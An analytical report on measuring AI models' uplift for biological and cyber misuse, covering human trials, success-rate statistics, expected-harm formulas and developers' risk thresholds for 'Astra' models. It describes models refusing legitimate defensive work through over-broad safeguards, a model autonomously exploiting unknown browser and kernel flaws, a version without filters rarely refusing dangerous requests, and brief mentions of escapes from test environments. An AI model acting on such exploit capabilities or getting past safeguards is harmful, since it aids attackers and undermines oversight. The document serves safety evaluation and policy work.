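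In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier treats very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills.

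The trial supports part of this argument. In the internet group, 55% of people succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, without AI or a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than anticipated, given how much the task relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Their planning figures, however, had assumed 53%. Video may explain some of the success, since people can watch techniques that are hard to describe in words.

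Jia and colleagues also cite the large number of biology graduates and the 7,500 students who take part in a yearly synthetic biology competition. This evidence is less convincing. It shows that many young people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory, both of which would be harder to get in secret.

The second and third core tasks were also much harder than the researchers expected. They had assumed that 58.5% and 42% of the internet group would succeed, but only 18% and 12% did. The reanalysis suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was only part of the problem on the second task. In the AI group, more people failed with an unsound plan than with a sound one. That is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, because better models can correct a plan more easily than they can improve someone's manual technique. But correct instructions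 alone would not have been enough for everyone, since 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan still failed.

The two sides agree that some skills are quick to learn and others take years. They disagree mainly about which skills a harmful project would need. The Active Site trial can't settle this, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Jia and colleagues add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. That tolerance helps a novice who can see whether an attempt has worked, but it helps much less when an error stays hidden until the end.

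### Novices or experts?

Some critics of these trials think novices are the wrong people to test. Experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. A developer that strengthens its safeguards only when novices succeed in a trial may act too late. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefense researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

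One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has over 300 million people but perhaps 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass harm, there would be about 300 such novices and 0.2 such experts. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. That is possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, so we can't tell which group poses the greater risk from their sizes alone. The desire to cause harm may also be more common in one group.

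The most dangerous group may not be the one that gains most from AI. An expert who can already do the work gets little uplift, while someone with a biology degree who lacks one or two skills may get much more, because a model could remove the only remaining obstacle. Neither an average for novices nor an average for experts would show this difference.

There is little direct evidence on people with training. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, 50 experts and 50 students wrote plans with or without GPT-4. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern fits the critics' argument. AI may help trained people less in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers were using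 AI a great deal but that it helped them less in the laboratory.

METR agrees that trials with experts are needed, and recommends that researchers start testing designs for them now. It says the first large trial used novices because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, so two small groups could easily be unequal from the start. Comparing each expert's work with and without AI would reduce this problem.

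Another approach is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot outside biology, participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a machine learning program run faster. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can measure how much more a newer model helps skilled people than an older one does, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

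Critics also want more realistic conditions. The Active Site participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions or email anyone for advice. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the trial, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker would have none of these restrictions and might work with other people. METR acknowledges that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

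The restrictions were there because help from other people could have hidden the effect of AI. A trial could instead give AI to only one group and every other realistic source of help to both. The comparison would still be fair, and the results would be more informative about real attackers. But the group without AI would probably do better than the one in 2025, so the measured uplift might be smaller even though both groups would be more capable of causing harm.

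## Designing tests around what the attacker needs

Testers must decide whose chance of success to measure before they choose tasks, budgets or scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, recommends starting with detailed scenarios that name the threat actor, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. CSIS would add the bottleneck the model removes and the physical constraints that remain. A scenario should also state how many failures the attacker can withstand and what they lose each time, because the choice of measure depends on both.

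### Matching the measure to the attacker

| Threat actor | What a failure costs | Main measure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attacking many weak targets | Little more than the price of a run | Expected cost per success | Many different targets, with a few attempts at each |
| Spies with one guarded target | Possibly the whole operation | Chance of success in the first one or two attempts | Active defenders who can end the attempt |
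| A group with a long technical project | Weeks or months of work | Share of complete chains that succeed | No free restarts, and no hints about hidden errors |

The measure can change which model looks more dangerous. If model A succeeds in 5% of attempts at $1 each, one success costs $20 on average. If model B succeeds in 60% of attempts at $30 each, one success costs $50. Model A would be more useful to the criminals and model B to the spies. If neither model can finish a project that takes months, the share of complete chains is zero for both.

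The attacker's goal should also determine what counts as a success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether models can exploit known software flaws. In ExploitGym, a model gets credit only for using the flaw that the testers assigned. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed with the assigned flaw but got in through a different old one that it recalled. OpenAI gives this as a reason to think the ExploitBench score is inflated. The score is inflated as a measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, but the older flaw would serve an attacker just as well if the target still had it.

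Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also depends on ignoring failed attempts. OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts let the model run its own code on the target. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts at every flaw would score at least 97%. That scoring is appropriate for criminals who have time to retry, but it doesn't show how likely a spy with one attempt would be to succeed.

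For long projects, Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks' worth of work on harmless organisms, with no guidance after the start, and recover from its own mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so the result applies to a well-equipped organization rather than a novice at home. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what score would indicate concerning uplift. Deciding before the next model takes the test would be better, because a developer that already has the score may be tempted to set the threshold just above it.

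### What zero successes prove

Zero successes in a test don't show that the true success rate is zero, only that it is probably below some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of n runs succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is close to 3/n for large n. The limit is 26% for 10 runs and 3% for 100.

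An attacker with a 3% success rate who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. When a test has no successes, the 95% upper bound is the success rate at which the same number of attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Such a test therefore gives little reassurance if the attacker can make as many attempts as the testers did.

Testers need many more runs than the attacker has attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a single attempt succeeds no more than 5% of the time, they need 59 failures in a row. To show that an attacker with ten attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, they need about 585.

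The same arithmetic puts the minimum expected cost per success at about a third of what the testers spent. If they spend $3,000 without a success, they can be 95% confident that a success costs at least about $1,000 on average.

One success in 100 runs proves that the task is possible but gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 4,000 to one in 18. The estimated cost per success would be 100 times the price of a run, but the true cost could be anywhere from about 18 to 4,000 times that price. Irregular's cost figures may have the same uncertainty.

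These bounds assume that the runs are independent and the success rate doesn't change. If testers make ten runs at each of ten tasks and all 100 runs fail, the 3% bound applies to the average over the tasks. The rate on any one task could still be as high as 26%. The bounds also apply only to the setup that the testers used. AISI's work on token budgets showed that a model may solve a task in long runs but never in short ones, however many short runs the testers make.

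Ruling out a success rate as low as one in 1,000 by testing the whole attack takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Testers can sometimes get by with fewer runs by measuring the stages of an attack separately. If each of three stages succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, but a few dozen runs per stage would give a rough estimate of each rate. Testers would start each stage after the first from a good result of the previous one. Multiplying the three rates could therefore overstate the danger, because in a real attack a barely adequate result at one stage may spoil the next.

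### How low the success rate has to be

The success rate that society can tolerate depends on how many attempts people will make and how much damage a success would do. Let N be the number of actors, k the number of attempts each one makes, p the success rate per attempt, and H the damage done by an actor who succeeds at least once. If the attempts are independent:

expected harm = N × [1 − (1 − p)^k] × H

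The part in square brackets is pass@k. When success is unlikely even after k attempts, it is close to k × p, which gives a simpler formula:

expected harm ≈ N × k × p × H

If T is the most expected harm that society will accept, the highest tolerable success rate is:

tolerable p ≈ T / (N × k × H)

Doubling the damage, the number of actors or the number of attempts halves the tolerable success rate. It is unrelated to the success rate that makes a model useful for honest work, which depends on how failures affect the user.

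In computer security, N and k can be very large, while the damage from a single success is usually limited. In biology, attempts are rare, but one success could kill a huge number of people. In both cases, the tolerable success rate can be too low for an ordinary test to detect. The number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a rate is about three divided by that rate, so it grows in proportion to the possible damage. When a single run takes weeks of laboratory work, testers can't realistically do that many, so they have to rely partly on other evidence, such as whether the model fails at an easier step that the attack requires.

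Choosing T is a political decision, and many people would accept less expected harm from a small chance of catastrophe than from a steady series of minor losses. Estimates of N and H are also very uncertain in biology, where there are few past cases. Even so, the formula shows which facts a claim of safety depends on. Someone who says that a 1% success rate is acceptable is also assuming something about how many people will try and what they could do.

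### Control groups, baselines and sample size

CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organizations and states separately, each with and without the model. It compares this with the marginal-risk approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what an actor could already do with existing tools.

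Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people add anything to it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the novices added nothing on many of the tests.

A single control group may not be enough, because ordinary tools now include earlier AI models. If 2% of novices succeed with a search engine, 6% with public AI, and 8% with a new model, the new model quadruples the success rate compared with the search engine but raises it by only a third compared with public AI. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the comparison with public AI, because it shows what withholding the model could prevent, while a government deciding how much to spend on other protections needs the comparison with the search engine.

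It also matters whether anyone could still withdraw the AI in the baseline. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose designing each trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold rise in performance. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. By a standard two-sided calculation, detecting a fivefold rise from that rate would take roughly 50 people in each group, while detecting a doubling would take more than 500.

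Testing for a fivefold rise in the success rate is a weak standard when the possible damage is extreme. When success is rare, doubling the success rate roughly doubles the expected harm, and a trial with 50 people per group would miss a doubling about four times out of five. The expected-harm formula is a better guide than a fixed multiple to the size of effect a trial should be able to detect.

Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against strict corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, because these corrections can hide real risks. They want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results, and to register their plans in advance with national AI safety institutes, which would review the methods and restrict access to dangerous details. Registration would help readers spot analyses that researchers chose after seeing the results, like the combined one in the Active Site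 trial.

Trials also have to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on a substitute predict results on other, similar tasks. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of an adequate match. At that threshold, the substitute leaves about three quarters of the variation in the other task's results unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction for the dangerous task itself.

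### Testing with safeguards off and on

Testing a model with safeguards off measures its underlying ability, which shows how strong the safeguards and the security around the model need to be. Testing it with safeguards on shows whether they are working, because it measures what a customer could get from the product.

Test results obtained with safeguards off, such as the Zero Energy results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also matter to people who will never use the models. Constantin reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

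Testing only the finished product can hide a weak layer of protection. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. With every safeguard on, the model refused all the requests in one set of dangerous biology tasks. But when SecureBio tested an early version without the separate filters that screen conversations, the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem and left users with one layer of protection instead of the two OpenAI intended.

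A safeguard has to work every time, so pass^k is the right measure for it. One OpenAI test gives a simulated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) instead reports the share of hostile cyber requests that the model refused, which rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would produce at least one unsafe answer about three times in five.

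The risk from the actual product should be lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and looks for misuse after the fact. An attacker who keeps trying may lose access. A realistic test with safeguards on would measure both how many attempts an attacker can make before losing access and how often those attempts get through.

### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

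In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Vaccaro and colleagues quote a separate Anthropic commitment to identify whether models "significantly help" individuals deploy such weapons, and a Google promise to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm.

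None of these phrases includes a required success rate. "Meaningful", "substantially" and "significantly" could each describe almost any increase. Google DeepMind's definition treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, so it is unclear how to classify a model that succeeds in 3% of attempts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds do name the actor, which helps. A state program can pay for many failures, so a model with a low success rate could still be valuable to it.

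OpenAI's cyber threshold is defined by what a model "can" do, so one genuine success would meet it if the word is read literally. For attackers who discard their failures, that wording is a better fit than "reliably produce and deploy", which another developer uses in its biological threshold.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for risk reports and external reviews. A risk report could give the success rates and numbers of attempts that a one-sentence threshold leaves out. Google DeepMind (2025), on a page updated in April 2026, describes additional "tracked capability levels" in some fields and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Applying safeguards early makes sense when a test can't measure the success rate precisely.

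A more exact threshold would specify the chance that a particular actor achieves a particular result within a set budget or number of attempts. That could work in computer security, where testers can run a model hundreds of times. In biology, an exact figure would suggest more precision than the evidence supports, because the Active Site trial's results were consistent with a wide range of effects.

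### Why OpenAI rated Astra High in biology

OpenAI based the High rating for GPT-6 Astra partly on four written tests, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from experts' scores. For three of them, the threshold was about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the test of tacit knowledge, it was the score the experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

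| Test | Threshold | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Astra passed three of the four thresholds by that count, but would have passed only two if refusals counted as failures. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six errors. Leaving out the refusals, as SecureBio does, would give about 86%. That is still above the threshold, so the rating on this test doesn't depend on assuming that the model knew the answer to every question it refused.

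None of these scores measures how often a novice with the model would succeed, and OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It calls the High rating precautionary and says it also considered outside tests, earlier laboratory studies and experts' attempts to get dangerous material out of the model. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests that Astra passed may have become too easy for models.

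For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of whether the model could predict the results of biological experiments. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of them. OpenAI set these thresholds with advice that included a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. The results are a reason not to rate the model Critical, but they are weak evidence of how far it is from that level, because nobody has shown how a score on these tests relates to real danger.

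### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI started acting on the cyber risk before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule it out. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

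The most direct evidence came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts supervised the model for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

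OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 targets resembling parts of its internal systems. Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. In Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but didn't break into any fully hardened target.

This is strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected software without human guidance. Whether the evidence covers "many" critical systems is a matter of judgment, since the threshold gives no number. In its account of the browser and operating system assessments, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts failed, so we can't tell how often Astra succeeds. A patient attacker could learn a lot from one success after 29 hours, but a defender estimating how many such attacks to expect would also need the success rate.

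Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI found that they are its most capable released models for cyber tasks, so a lower cyber rating would have been hard to justify. It also found that both had become worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, and adjusted what they refuse. A capability rating doesn't change when safeguards weaken, so it can't replace testing a model with its safeguards on.

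### Prices, realism and expense

Testers who measure cost per success can separate changes in price from changes in the model. When Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, it assumed that both models cost the same per token. A success with Astra then cost about a third as much, so the saving came from the model's efficiency rather than a price cut. Publishing token counts, as Irregular suggests, would let anyone update the figure when prices change.

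Another objection is that outsiders can't copy real attackers, who may have better tools, more patience or stolen information. CSIS agrees that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks or real crises, and adds that testers shouldn't try to reproduce them after recent escapes from test environments. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better instructions, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

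A test can be useful without copying an attacker exactly. Testers can measure a model under conditions less favorable than a real attacker would face, then under more favorable ones. If testers would choose the same safeguards based on either result, the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, they know which conditions to investigate further.

Better tests also cost more. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the internet group's success rate would cost about $13 million, and the models might be out of date by the time it finished. Developers can limit the expense by starting with cheap tests and paying for a trial only when those can't rule out a serious risk. Public money could also help. CSIS wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities, where several developers'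 models could go through the same tests.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving time by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula based on earlier trials. Researchers would then run new trials mainly as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift was too high. This could work for written tasks, but there are too few trials of laboratory work to produce a trustworthy formula. Developers will therefore have to make some decisions before they have the evidence.

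### The cost of false alarms

Cautious decisions can also do harm. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous can end up restricting something harmless, and even when the model really is dangerous, wrongly suspecting a user can stop honest work.

False alarms about users are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. If ten of a model's 100,000 users are malicious, and a safeguard stops 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, it will stop nine attackers and about 1,000 honest people. That may be acceptable if one attacker could start an epidemic, but it is much harder to justify if the attackers want to steal small sums and the honest users are repairing hospital networks.

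Restricting defenders can also help attackers, because a flaw that nobody has repaired is easier to exploit. In the expected-harm formula, a safeguard may reduce the number of people who can attack with AI while raising the success rate of those who remain. Counting only the attacks prevented will overstate the safeguard's benefit.

OpenAI admitted before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. Testers could measure this friction by running a set of ordinary defensive and scientific tasks with safeguards on and reporting how many the safeguards interrupt.

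Developers can reduce this drawback by giving approved users more access. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. It makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. In November it introduced a specialized security model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model as trained to find flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set.

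Approval can make a large difference, as it apparently did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. But applying for access takes time and some knowledge of security. Small organizations need the help most, but they often have no security staff, so they may be the least likely to get it.
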